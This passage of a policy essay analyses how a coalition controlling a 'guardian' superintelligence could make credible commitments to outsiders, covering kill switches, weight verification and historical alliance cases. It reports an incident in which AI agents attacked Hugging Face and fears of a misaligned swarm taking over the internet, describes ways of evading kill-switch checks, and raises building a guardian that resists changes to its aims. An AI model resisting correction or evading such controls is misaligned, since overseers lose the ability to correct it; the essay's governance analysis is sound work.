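In MacAskill's plan, only the founding members' leaders could use the kill switches in the project's data centres. Giving outsiders their own switch would bind the coalition much more strongly, because they could use it without first winning a vote or a lawsuit.

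An outsider could test the switch in a yearly drill, for instance, by shutting down the guardian for an hour while its inspectors watched. But a successful drill proves only that the switch works at the sites the inspectors know about. The coalition could keep a copy of the model weights elsewhere. If it physically controls the buildings, it could also disconnect the switch without warning just before breaking its word.

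An outsider could also misuse the switch, and safeguards against misuse make the switch less useful against the coalition. Suppose five outside states hold switches, and each independently has a 2 per cent chance per year of misusing its own. If any one of them can stop the guardian, the chance of a wrongful shutdown is nearly 10 per cent a year. If three must agree, it falls below one in 10,000. Now suppose the coalition turns aggressive and has a 40 per cent chance of bribing or frightening each holder into inaction. If any one state can stop the guardian, the shutdown still works 99 times in 100, but if three must agree, it works only 68 times in 100.

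A switch that pauses the guardian for a few weeks might be a sensible compromise. It would give other states time to react to an abuse, and a false alarm would do limited harm. But a rival could use the pause to rush ahead with its own superintelligence, so the coalition would probably insist that the rival's largest data centres shut down for the same period.

### Limits built into the guardian

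The coalition could instead build the promise into the guardian's aims, so that the AI would refuse an order to conquer a neighbour or rig its elections. If this worked, it would solve the commitment problem better than a treaty, because the limit would hold even if every member government changed its mind. The coalition could publish the guardian's constitution, but outsiders would still need to check whether the AI follows it and whether somebody could later retrain it to follow a different one.

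In 2026 even developers can't be sure that their models will follow such rules, so they can't honestly guarantee to Beijing that the models will. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who believes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

With better access, inspectors could take a digital fingerprint of the weights they had examined, then check that the guardian was running those weights and no others. But they would need to trust the hardware that reported the fingerprint, and the coalition would have to let a rival's experts near its most valuable secret. Even for their proposed agreement to halt superintelligence, under which no guardian would exist, Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information as a drawback of verification.

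Whoever can retrain the guardian can undo its limits. The coalition might make that difficult by designing the guardian to resist changes to its aims, but then the coalition would also be unable to correct a mistake.

### The slowdown that AI companies promised

In September 2026, leaders of the largest American AI companies called for slower development of their own technology. The episode shows how a rival government responds when the leader of a race offers to hold back, although the companies' leaders didn't speak for a coalition of states and their main aim was safety.

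IFP, an American think tank, reports that in July over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned swarm might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet.

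*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea within nine hours. Altman also said OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do.

The commitments were much narrower than the headlines suggested. Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators ongoing access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents.
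2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Amodei also said that any slowdown by democracies alone must not exceed the lead American companies have over authoritarian countries, chiefly China. He thought an extra year or two to work on alignment could greatly reduce the danger, but the best Chinese models are only some months behind. Most of that extra time would therefore have to come from an agreement with China.

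For China, a slowdown with this limit is not very reassuring. If the Americans are seven months ahead and slow down by six, they are still ahead, and they can speed up again whenever they like. Amodei's essay also combined the offer of restraint with a plan to keep China behind, in line with Anthropic's view that democracies must lead in AI. The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) reports that he warned a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world" and called for continued restrictions on chip sales.

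China's foreign ministry answered within two days. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The state-run Global Times' *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026) argued that the companies wanted to keep their market dominance, and pointed out that they were still adding computing power and releasing new models.

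Some Americans were just as suspicious. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise the call was "just another bid for regulatory capture". He and Global Times disagree about nearly everything else, but both saw that words alone prove little. A statement is more convincing when it comes with a sacrifice that an insincere speaker would be unwilling to make. Altman's delay of the stock-market listing was a sacrifice, though investors bore much of it and it gave China nothing. Fewer chips in American data centres, or fewer restrictions on China's, would have been a stronger signal to Beijing.

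The companies also couldn't commit their government. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list President Trump's opposition among the obstacles to a slowdown, along with competition and the profit motive. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, also thinks competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month. They agreed to set up an AI dialogue, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists these as one of eight results, none of which mentions a slowdown. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord on internal monitoring, outside reviews and board oversight. Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary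 Super Intelligence Accord* (2026) describes it as voluntary and not legally binding. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reported that by November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He now proposed legislation with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. But he called a pause infeasible and undesirable, and wanted the United States to keep its export controls while seeking an agreement with China.

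The evaluators are probably the most useful part of this for an outsider, because they can produce evidence that doesn't depend on a chief executive's word. Banks have long accepted supervisors who work alongside their staff, but those supervisors report to a government that can punish the bank. Chinese officials have only the word of evaluators whom an American company has let in. IFP recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures that both countries could use.

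## Collective defence and collective security as mandates for the guardian

A coalition's promises to outsiders depend partly on whom its guardian is meant to act against. Under a collective defence mandate, the guardian protects the members from everyone else, while under a collective security mandate it acts against any aggressor, including a member.

### The two mandates

The political scientist Arnold Wolfers distinguished collective defence from collective security in *Discord and Collaboration* (1962). States in a collective defence pact unite against outsiders, usually with a particular one in mind. A collective security system has no enemy until somebody breaks the peace, so in theory any member could become the enemy, as Cottrell and Harrison (1968) point out. Inis Claude, in *Power and International Relations* (1962), adds that members must help any victim against any aggressor,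 whatever they think of either.

Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty is the usual model of collective defence. It treats an armed attack on one member in Europe or North America as an attack on all, and obliges each ally to take "such action as it deems necessary". NATO has invoked it once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

The League of Nations and the United Nations are the models of collective security. Under Article 16 of the League's Covenant, a member that went to war in breach of its promises counted as having attacked all the others, and they had to cut off trade with it. But in 1921 the members decided that each would judge for itself whether a breach had occurred. Kolb (2007), in *The Eternal Problem of Collective Security*, thinks this crippled the system. Chapter VII of the UN Charter leaves that judgement to the Security Council, whose decisions bind every member. The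 Council can also act against a "threat to the peace" before anyone attacks.

Politicians often call NATO a collective security organisation. Wolfers suspected that Americans, who disliked alliances, found them easier to accept under that name. A guardian coalition would have the same reason to mislabel a collective defence mandate as collective security. Lagon's *The Illusions of Collective Security* quotes the political scientist Richard Betts, who proposes judging collective security systems by what is unique to them, which for a guardian is its readiness to act against members of its own coalition.

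Kolb says that collective security aims to include every state, so that any aggressor is a member. A guardian controlled by nine states can't meet that condition. Lagon defines collective security more narrowly, as a promise by the members of a group to act against any member that attacks another. Under that definition, the nine would police one another but have no duties to outsiders. To reassure outsiders, a mandate would have to protect every state from every other, even though only nine states controlled the guardian. The table uses this wider version of collective security.

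### Five cases

| Case | Collective defence | Collective security |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider attacks a member | Act against the outsider | Act against the outsider |
| A member attacks an outsider | Do nothing, or even protect the member | Act against the member |
| One outsider attacks another | No duty to act | Act against the attacker |
| An outsider trains a rival superintelligence | Not covered, since nobody has attacked | Covered only if somebody rules it a threat to the peace |
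| A member secretly trains one | Not covered | Covered on the same terms as for an outsider |

When an outsider attacks a member, the two mandates usually require the same response, but they may not if the member struck first. Suppose the excluded rival bombs a data centre in the Netherlands because Dutch hackers have just disabled its missile warning system. The Netherlands' allies would probably see the bombing as an attack on them all. A guardian with a collective-security mandate would have to determine which side attacked first.

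A defence pact does not protect an outsider that a member attacks. In 1974 Turkey, a NATO member, invaded Cyprus, a non-member, after a coup there backed by the Greek military government. NATO's treaty contains no procedure for using force against a member, and the alliance did not try to expel the Turkish army. A defence mandate may even make members more willing to attack outsiders, because their allies may defend them if the victim strikes back on their territory.

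When one state outside the coalition attacks another, members with a collective-defence mandate may help the victim but don't have to. A collective-security mandate requires them to help if the case qualifies, so they must first decide whether it does. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China, and few governments recognise Taiwan as a state. If China invaded, the guardian's controllers would have to decide whether one state had attacked another or a government was fighting a civil war, and better surveillance wouldn't settle that question.

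Training a superintelligence is not an armed attack, whoever does it. The closest precedent in collective security is the UN's treatment of North Korea, which the Security Council sanctioned under Chapter VII after the country's first nuclear test in 2006. But when Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981 without the Council's authorization, the Council unanimously condemned the raid as a violation of the Charter. By that standard, it would also violate the Charter for a guardian to destroy a foreign laboratory on the coalition's orders alone.

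A member that secretly trained its own superintelligence would be a threat under the same rule. Applied consistently, the rule would also make the guardian a threat, because it is a superintelligence controlled by a few states. The coalition needs a rule that permits only its own system, and neither collective defence nor collective security provides one.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a better model for that rule. It allows five states to have nuclear weapons and forbids them to its other members. But they agreed to the ban by joining, and the five promised in return to pursue disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and the treaty doesn't bind them. A guardian coalition, by contrast, would enforce its monopoly against states that had not agreed to it.

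### Would a guardian accuse its own side?

A collective-security mandate should reassure outsiders more than a defence mandate, because the guardian would defend them against the coalition's members, the states they fear. To stop an aggressor among the members, the guardian must be able to disable their own armed forces, which a defence mandate never requires. Giving the guardian this power would make the members' promise to outsiders more convincing.

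The argument assumes that a guardian run by one side will sometimes name that side as the aggressor. It wouldn't have to do so reliably. Suppose that a member gains 1 by attacking an outsider if nobody interferes and loses 3 if the guardian stops it. If the guardian acts with probability d, attacking pays only when

1 − d > 3 × d

so any d above a quarter is enough to deter the member. A biased guardian that acted against its own side three times in ten would still protect outsiders in this example.

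However, d would probably be lowest for the strongest member, which has the most power to attack. Under MacAskill's voting rules, d would be zero for the United States, because the other members could not reach a simple or two-thirds majority without American votes. The United States could also protect any friendly state by withholding its votes.

The coalition could bar an accused member from voting. If the United States were accused, it would lose its veto, but a major decision would still need the agreement of six of the eight remaining founding members, so three friendly governments could block action. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only when the Security Council votes on a peaceful settlement, so a permanent member can veto enforcement against itself.

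Outsiders have some historical reason for suspicion. Tsagourias and White, in *Collective Security*, describe how Athens commanded the common forces of the Delian League, an alliance of Greek cities, and enforced its rules on the others. Cottrell and Harrison remark that some of the Latin American countries in the Rio Pact, a 1947 collective security agreement with the United States, might privately admit to fearing the United States most. In April 1965 American troops landed in the Dominican Republic during a civil war. The Organization of American States did not treat this as aggression, and the next month it voted to create an inter-American force, which the American troops then joined.

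The Suez crisis of 1956 is the best evidence that a coalition can restrain its own members, at least when the strongest of them wants to. Britain and France attacked Egypt together with Israel, and the United States, their most powerful ally, opposed them. It backed a call for a ceasefire in the UN General Assembly and withheld financial help while the pound was under pressure. British and French troops had left by the end of December. The crisis is little evidence, however, about who would restrain the strongest member.

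One remedy is to let another body name the aggressor, such as a court where most of the judges come from outside the coalition. The coalition would promise to carry out the court's rulings. Because it would still control the guardian, it could break that promise, but it could not do so secretly.

Another option is to write a definition of aggression into the guardian's constitution. The definition the UN General Assembly adopted in 1974 lists acts such as invasion, bombardment and blockade. Under it, whichever state uses force first in breach of the Charter is presumed to be the aggressor, but the Security Council can decide otherwise. A guardian could apply the presumption without that exception. This would work fairly well for tanks crossing a border but badly for an anonymous cyberattack. It would also favour states that are content with existing borders.

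### Can collective security work at all?

In *Concerts, Collective Security, and the Future of Europe* (1991), Charles and Clifford Kupchan argued that collective security deters better than ordinary alliances because an aggressor faces a much larger group of states. States that regularly cooperate under shared rules also learn more about one another's intentions, so they are less likely to arm out of fear.

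The Kupchans wanted a small group of major powers to manage the European system after the Cold War. Humphreys, in *Concerts as a Mode of Ordering in World Politics*, lists them among several scholars who took the nineteenth-century Concert of Europe as a model. More recently, Charles Kupchan and Richard Haass proposed a global concert of China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia and the United States, as Aspenia Online reports. They would choose members for their power and influence rather than their form of government. A guardian coalition of nine democracies would choose them mostly for their form of government. The Kupchans' argument therefore supports a collective-security guardian mainly if the coalition admits the excluded rival.

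Critics of collective security think that states won't honour such a general promise. Kissinger, in *Diplomacy*, argues that an alliance creates a precise obligation, whereas collective security leaves the response in each case to depend on the mood at the time. Lagon thinks alliances against a named enemy work best, pacts against unnamed outsiders next best, and collective security worst. Betts adds that people turn to collective security more by default than for its merits, because an alliance without an enemy seems empty.

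Mearsheimer gave the most detailed list of objections in his 1994 attack on international institutions. He named nine requirements that collective security would have to meet, and a capable guardian would change how hard many of them are:

- **Speed.** The United States needed more than six months to assemble the coalition that freed Kuwait from Iraq in 1991. A guardian could act within hours.
- **Sharing the burden.** Each state hopes that others will do the fighting. The members would have paid for the guardian beforehand, so nobody would have to send an army.
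- **Willingness to fight.** States that hate war enough to renounce it may be reluctant to wage one for a stranger. They would find it easier to approve an operation that killed no one.
- **Escalation.** Collective security can turn a local war into an international one. A guardian might end the war before it spread, but not if the aggressor could still use nuclear weapons.
- **Old enmities.** Many Europeans would have resented German or Russian troops keeping order in their countries. A machine might cause less resentment, unless people saw it as a German or Russian machine.

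The other four would remain. Somebody would still have to tell the aggressor from the victim and decide what to do when an invasion does some good. Mearsheimer's example is Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia in 1979, which drove Pol Pot from power. Governments would still protect their friends. He doubted that the United States would ever use force against Britain or Israel. Parliaments would still want to debate each use of force, which they could hardly do if the guardian acted within hours.

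A guardian solves most of the problems of acting together but few of the problems of judging fairly. This may leave a wrongly accused state worse off than under the League or the UN, where it could hope that most governments would refuse to send soldiers to enforce a bad decision. A guardian needs no soldiers, so the state loses that protection.

Lagon also quotes Josef Joffe's objection that collective security presupposes the common commitment to peace it is supposed to create. If all states share that commitment, they don't need the system. Mearsheimer himself thought a similar criticism unfair, since the system exists to deal with the few states that don't share the commitment. A guardian needs even less agreement, because it could keep the peace among states that all wanted war, as long as those who controlled it did not.

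Claude thought collective security needed nearly universal membership and power spread among several states, so that no state could defy all the others. A guardian would give the system more than enough power, but nine states would control it. Governments have refused to create even a common army, which would have been far easier to resist than a superintelligence. Article 43 of the Charter asks UN members to make troops available to the Security Council, but they never have. Kolb thinks they saw giving the UN its own forces as a danger to their sovereignty.

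### Ethiopia, 1935

Italy invaded Ethiopia, a fellow member of the League, on 3 October 1935. Within days the League's Council found that Italy had gone to war in breach of the Covenant, and 50 of the 54 members accepted the finding. The members of a collective security system thus accused a great power that belonged to it.

The League's mandate shrank rather than widened. Nobody authorised force. The members restricted trade with Italy from November, but each controlled its own sanctions, and these left out oil. Britain kept the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships. The British and French governments wanted Italy's help against Germany, and in December their foreign ministers secretly agreed on a plan to give Italy much of Ethiopia. Italian troops took the capital, Addis Ababa, in May 1936, and the League lifted the sanctions in July.

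A guardian could have stopped the Italian army at the coast. But Britain and France had milder means available and chose not to use them, because they still hoped for an alliance with Italy. If they had controlled a guardian, they would probably have found a reason to hold it back too.

### Korea, 1950

North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950, when neither belonged to the UN. Two days later, the Security Council recommended that UN members help South Korea. It could do so only because the Soviet Union was boycotting the Council's meetings over who held China's seat, and so wasn't there to veto the recommendation.

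The UN Security Council authorised the force that fought in Korea, but the United States controlled it. In July 1950 the Council asked the United States to name a commander and allowed him to fly the UN flag. Fifteen other countries sent combat troops, but the commander, General Douglas MacArthur, took his orders from the American government.

The mandate then widened. The Council had asked members to repel the attack and restore peace. Once MacArthur had driven the North Koreans back, the General Assembly endorsed a unified Korea under an elected government, and his troops advanced towards the Chinese border. China entered the war in October. Collective security had saved South Korea, but the attempt to unify the country led to nearly three more years of fighting, which ended in July 1953 close to where the war had begun.

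### Kosovo, 1999

In March 1999 NATO began bombing Yugoslavia to stop Serbian forces from killing and expelling ethnic Albanians in the province of Kosovo. Nobody had attacked a NATO member, so Article 5 did not apply. Russia and China would have vetoed a UN resolution authorising the bombing, so the alliance's 19 governments approved it themselves.

NATO controlled the operation under an American general, Wesley Clark. Allied governments could object to targets, but the United States kept some of its aircraft, including its stealth bombers, under separate national command. During the 78 days of bombing, the targets expanded from air defences and troops to bridges, power supplies and the state television station in Belgrade. In April the alliance's leaders also expanded its formal purpose by adopting a new strategy that included operations beyond collective defence.

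Outsiders learned from NATO's intervention, which many people think was right, that a defensive alliance can give itself a new task when its members agree and nobody can stop them. Kolb argues that when Western coalitions act without the Council, "rogue" states conclude that they need weapons of mass destruction to deter an attack. Outsiders would have the same worry about a guardian with a purely defensive mandate, because the nine could extend the mandate by their own vote.

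### Libya, 2011

The Western powers did get permission to intervene in Libya. On 17 March 2011, with Muammar Gaddafi's army approaching the rebel city of Benghazi, the Security Council authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians but ruled out a foreign occupation. Ten members voted in favour, and Russia, China, Germany, India and Brazil abstained.

France, Britain and the United States began air strikes two days later, and NATO took command by the end of the month. In April the leaders of the three countries wrote that they could not imagine a future for Libya with Gaddafi in power. The bombing continued as the rebels advanced, until they captured and killed Gaddafi in October. In 2016 a British House of Commons committee concluded that a limited operation to protect civilians had drifted into regime change.

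Defenders of the operation reply that civilians were not safe while Gaddafi ruled. But Russia and China said that NATO had abused the resolution, and cited Libya when they opposed Western proposals on Syria. Gaddafi had given up his nuclear weapons programme in 2003 in return for better relations with the West. In March 2011 the North Korean government called that bargain a trick to disarm Libya before invading it.

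The resolution had no end date. Once the bombing began, Russia could not stop it, because the United States, Britain or France could veto any attempt to withdraw permission. A guardian coalition could avoid this by having each authorisation lapse after 30 days unless the voters renew it. In Libya, such a rule would have required a new vote in April, six months before Gaddafi fell. But a guardian might overthrow a government in a few days, so the coalition would also have to limit what the guardian may do before an authorisation expires.

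## Members' fears of entrapment and abandonment

Limits on the guardian's powers matter to the coalition's members too, because all of them face the consequences when it acts. A member may be drawn into a war over another member's quarrel, or may ask for help and not get it.

### Snyder's dilemma

*The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (Snyder, 1984) explains why a state can't easily guard against both abandonment and entrapment. A firm commitment to an ally lowers the risk of abandonment, because the ally has less reason to look elsewhere. But it raises the risk of entrapment, because an ally that is sure of support may become more stubborn and aggressive. A loose commitment keeps the ally cautious but makes abandonment more likely. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) sees the same problem in Australia's relations with the United States. Critics say that the Australian government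 risks losing the alliance by keeping its distance on defence spending and China, but moving closer could draw Australia into conflicts that don't serve its interests.

A firm, explicit promise to an ally deters an adversary best, while a vague one gives more bargaining power over the ally. Before 1914 the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, saw that Britain's growing ties with France and Russia made Germany feel encircled. He did little to reassure Germany because he feared that France and Russia would abandon Britain if he tried. A guardian coalition could have the same trouble reassuring an excluded rival, since the members nearest to the rival may see any concession as the start of their own abandonment.

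Fighting for an ally isn't always entrapment. In *High, Dry and Allied*, Rubin describes a collective defence duty, a formal obligation to defend an ally that comes under armed attack. A member that honours this duty after an unprovoked attack is only doing what it agreed to do. The member is entrapped if the ally picked the fight because it could count on help, or if the duty grows to cover a quarrel the member never agreed to join.

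Refusing to support an ally isn't always abandonment. In his account of Europe before 1914, Snyder uses "abandonment" to mean breaking a specific obligation to an ally. The United States broke no such obligation when it opposed Britain and France over Suez, because NATO's treaty didn't cover Egypt. The disagreement still did both allies serious harm.

### What a shared guardian changes

The risk of entrapment is greater with a guardian AI than in an ordinary alliance. A member of an ordinary alliance can keep its promise half-heartedly, by sending a field hospital instead of a division or by arriving late. A guardian AI acts on one decision for the whole coalition, and if it disables a rival's radars, the rival will probably blame all nine members.

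The guardian may also act faster than governments can consult. *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020) warned that AI would strain allies' complex decision-making by speeding up combat and helping adversaries spread mistrust among them. If a guardian has only minutes to act, its controllers must settle most questions before they know which members will quarrel.

Abandonment would also be worse than in NATO. Under MacAskill's plan, members give up training frontier models outside the project. A country that NATO failed to defend in 1960 would still have had its own army, but a member that the guardian fails to defend may have nothing that works against an opponent with advanced AI.

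Some of Snyder's trade-offs nearly disappear. Members no longer have to worry about whether their partners will send troops, only about how they will vote. They also have less reason to fear that a partner will change sides. Snyder thought the dilemma was milder in the Cold War than before 1914, because western Europe had no real alternative to the United States. A coalition with a decisive strategic advantage would be an extreme case of this lack of alternatives. Its strongest member could neglect its partners without fear of losing them, which would give those partners a new worry.

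Vagueness is also less useful to a coalition with a guardian AI than to an ordinary alliance. Allied governments can leave it unclear what they would do in a crisis and decide when it comes. The coalition can give its guardian vague instructions too, but if troops cross a border before anyone can vote, the AI has to interpret those instructions, even if it ends up doing nothing.

### A border dispute

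Suppose one of the nine members disputes a valley with the excluded rival. The member builds a road there, and the rival moves 40,000 troops to its edge. The member says the troops will invade within twelve hours and asks the guardian to disable the rival's forces. The strongest member has half the guardian's computers and most of the coalition's weapons. A distant member has one data centre and no quarrel with the rival.

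The coalition might have any of three rules. The guardian could act automatically when certain written conditions are met, or only if all nine governments consent, or on behalf of those that agree while the others opt out. Each member's main fear depends on the rule:

| Rule | Threatened member | Strongest member | Distant member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic action | Its case may fall outside the written conditions | Nuclear retaliation over a valley it doesn't care about | Retaliation for a decision it had no part in |
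| Unanimous consent | A single veto leaves it alone | Other members can stop it from acting | The rival may threaten it to get a veto |
| Right to opt out | The strongest member may opt out | It bears most of the risk if others opt out | The rival may not believe that it has opted out |

Automatic action does most to embolden the threatened member. Suppose that, compared with compromising, the member gains 1 if it refuses and the rival backs down, but there is a 30 per cent chance that the rival fights. Fighting alone, the member would lose 5, so refusing is worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5, or −0.8, and it does better to compromise. With the guardian's help it would lose only 1, which raises the value of refusing to 0.4. The other eight members then face a confrontation they could have avoided. The guarantee may also make the rival less likely to fight, which is the best argument for it.

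The strongest member would try to limit this danger beforehand by writing narrow conditions, such as having the guardian defend only undisputed territory. Russia used such a limit in autumn 2020, when it declined to fight for Armenia because their treaty covered Armenia itself and not Nagorno-Karabakh, where the fighting was. The condition would protect the other members from entrapment, but the threatened member would lose its guarantee in the valley where it needs one. The distant member would also want narrow conditions, and might ask the coalition to move the data centre out of its territory.

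Under unanimous consent, the threatened member needs eight other governments to agree. If each is independently 90 per cent likely to agree, the chance that all eight do is 0.9⁸, or about 43 per cent. The threatened member would therefore have good reason to compromise over the valley. The rival has to frighten or bribe only one government, and would probably choose the distant member, which has the least to gain from agreeing. The strongest member can always refuse, so it is safe from entrapment. If it wants to act and another member refuses, it may use its own forces instead.

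The right to opt out benefits the members very unequally. If the strongest member withdraws half the computers, the operation may be impossible, so its opt-out is close to a veto. The distant member's withdrawal makes almost no difference, and although that member can announce that its data centre is taking no part, the rival can't easily check this and may attack the building anyway. The threatened member would mostly bargain with the strongest one, and might offer it bases or trade to stay in.

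A mixed rule might work better than any of these. The guardian could automatically stop troops that cross an agreed line, but would need the consent of six members to disable forces inside the rival's territory. If each of the other eight governments again had a 90 per cent chance of agreeing, the threatened member would get the five votes it needs more than 99 per cent of the time. If each had only a 60 per cent chance, it would still succeed about 59 per cent of the time, compared with less than 2 per cent under unanimous consent. However, the automatic part would require the two sides to have agreed where the line is, which they haven't done in a disputed valley.

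The danger also depends on what the member asks for. Stopping a column of trucks is much less likely to start a nuclear war than disabling the rival's forces, which the rival may see as the start of an attempt to disarm it. In the earlier example of a strike on 100 nuclear weapons, at least one would probably survive. A distant member might reasonably refuse to take that risk over another member's road.

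### How often alliances entrap

Michael Beckley (2015), in *The Myth of Entangling Alliances*, argues that alliances have almost never dragged the United States into conflict. Lind (2016) reports in *Article Review 52* that Beckley examined all 188 militarised disputes that the United States took part in between 1948 and 2010, looking for evidence that an alliance had drawn it in against its own interests. He found some in 18 disputes, which belonged to five larger conflicts: the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995–96, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo. Even in these, he thinks the evidence is mixed, because American leaders had other motives or limited their support, or because allies held them back.

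Lind objects that Beckley's definition of entanglement is too narrow, because an alliance can change what leaders think the national interest is. American planners argued that they had to fight in Vietnam to keep their credibility with Japan and NATO, although their NATO allies wanted them to stay out. Beckley calls this "self-entrapment" and blames American leaders, whereas Lind considers it a form of entanglement. She also points out that he examined 18 disputes closely but not the other 170, which include the Korean War, the Berlin crises and the Cuban missile crisis. American leaders worried in all of these about how allies would judge them. If such cases count, alliances contributed to some of the most dangerous moments of the Cold War, and the rarity of those moments is not very reassuring.

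In *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?*, a review of the wider research for RAND, Priebe, Rooney and colleagues (2021) take a position between the two. They conclude that concern for allies' interests, or for America's reputation with them, contributed to the wars in Korea, Vietnam and Libya and to two crises in the Taiwan Strait. But they report that scholars have found no war in which the United States fought for an ally that had behaved aggressively because it felt sure of American support. The disagreement is therefore partly about words, since alliances have sometimes helped to pull the United States into wars, but reckless allies have seldom, if ever, done so on purpose.

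Weak promises don't always prevent entrapment. The Strategist's *How allies pull the US toward nuclear conflict* describes how the US kept its commitments to Taiwan vague so that Taiwan couldn't drag it into a war, yet still came under pressure to act when China shelled the islands of Quemoy and Matsu in 1958. In 1854 Britain went to war with Russia on the side of the Ottoman Empire, though no treaty obliged it to.

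Beckley's findings are only partly reassuring for a guardian coalition. He credits American leaders with avoiding entanglement by putting loopholes in treaties, shirking burdensome commitments and balancing the demands of many allies. A guardian that acted automatically would remove most of these options. His study also covers only the United States, which usually leads its alliances. He mentions that American leaders often had to cajole reluctant allies into joining a fight, so the same record is less reassuring for the allies. Peh, Park and Paik (2026) argue that weaker states can fear entrapment by a stronger ally because they have little control over it but still face the consequences. If the United States held 52 per cent of the votes, its partners would have more reason to fear being drawn into its quarrels than the reverse.

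The same study contains some evidence about abandonment. Beckley found at least seven cases in which the United States broke a security commitment or restrained an ally from attacking, and at least four in which allies kept the United States from escalating. He doesn't say how many of the seven were broken commitments. Since he looked only at conflicts that involved the United States, he would also have missed allies that it left to fight alone.

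### Sharing the bomb in NATO

NATO is the closest precedent for a guardian, since its members have long relied on weapons that only a few of them control. By the late 1950s Soviet missiles could reach American cities, and European governments doubted that Washington would risk those cities to defend Europe. Washington's main answer was the Multilateral Force, a proposed fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several countries. Kustnetsov notes in *The Multilateral Force debates* that the fleet's purpose was mainly political, because the United States would still have had 95 per cent of NATO's nuclear weapons. Washington hoped to reassure its allies and give West Germany less reason to build a bomb.

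The fleet would not have solved the problem of abandonment, because the American president would still have decided whether it fired. The Wilson Center's *Present at the Undoing* traces the Dutch government's doubts through its cabinet minutes. The foreign ministry saw political advantages in joining, but the defence minister called the fleet "inefficient, superfluous, and therefore undesirable". The Dutch committed 20 to 25 men to a test ship but never decided whether to join the force itself. France opposed the plan, Britain proposed an alternative that may have been meant to kill it, and in December 1964 President Johnson decided not to press for an agreement. The United States then offered its allies consultation, which NATO's *Nuclear Planning Group* describes as a move away from sharing ownership and control. The consultation took place through a committee of defence ministers that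 first met in April 1967.

But consultation did not give the allies a veto. *No Annihilation Without Representation*, a history of how NATO would have decided to use nuclear weapons, shows that Washington consistently refused to give them one, which would have let any of the fifteen members block the weapons' use. Under guidelines agreed in Athens in 1962, the amount of consultation depended on the attack: very little after a Soviet nuclear strike, probably some after a large conventional invasion, and a discussion in NATO's council before anyone used nuclear weapons against a smaller or more ambiguous attack. In 1968 the allies also agreed to give "special weight" to the countries most directly affected, such as those where the weapons would be fired or explode.

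People proposed rules for NATO similar to those in the border dispute. The strategist Klaus Knorr suggested that all fifteen members decide by consensus in peacetime and that five of them decide by majority in war, so three countries without nuclear weapons could outvote the United States and Britain. Lauris Norstad, a former NATO commander, proposed deciding by majority vote but letting a dissenting country withhold any nuclear forces it hadn't already committed to NATO. The alliance adopted neither plan. When Canadian and British representatives suggested giving NATO's council a veto, American officials replied that an enemy could then paralyse the alliance by destroying one channel of communication.

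Not all the allies were eager for control. In the 1950s some Danish officials feared that if voters knew Denmark had a say in using nuclear weapons, they would press the government to refuse. West Germany wanted Washington to consult it, but it also wanted a quick decision, because a slow one could leave much of the country in ruins. It therefore saw advantages in leaving the final decision to the Americans. A threatened member of a guardian coalition might likewise prefer a fast guardian under somebody else's control to a slow one that it could veto.

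Exercises revealed further problems. In 1975, commanders' requests to use nuclear weapons took so long to reach capitals that the commanders had to send warnings before the requests themselves. A participant in a 1968 exercise noticed that staff officers were working out how to make the military situation sound desperate enough to win approval. The member in the border dispute would have the same incentive to exaggerate, so the guardian's controllers would need a source of information independent of that member.

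NATO left its procedures vague because clear ones would have divided the allies. The vagueness helped hold the alliance together in peacetime, though it might have caused chaos in a war. NATO was fortunate that nobody ever tested the arrangement. A coalition may have to make decisions about its guardian many times a year, so it is less likely to avoid such a test if it leaves the hardest questions open.

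### Why France built its own bomb

France wasn't satisfied with consultation. *The Role of French Nuclear Deterrence* (Vigilant, 2026) traces France's distrust to 1940, when the country collapsed within weeks and its allies couldn't save it, and to its exclusion from the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. France began a military nuclear programme in 1954. Two years later, the Suez crisis convinced many French leaders that Washington could force its allies to act against their own interests. France tested a bomb in 1960 and put its first nuclear bombers on alert in 1964.

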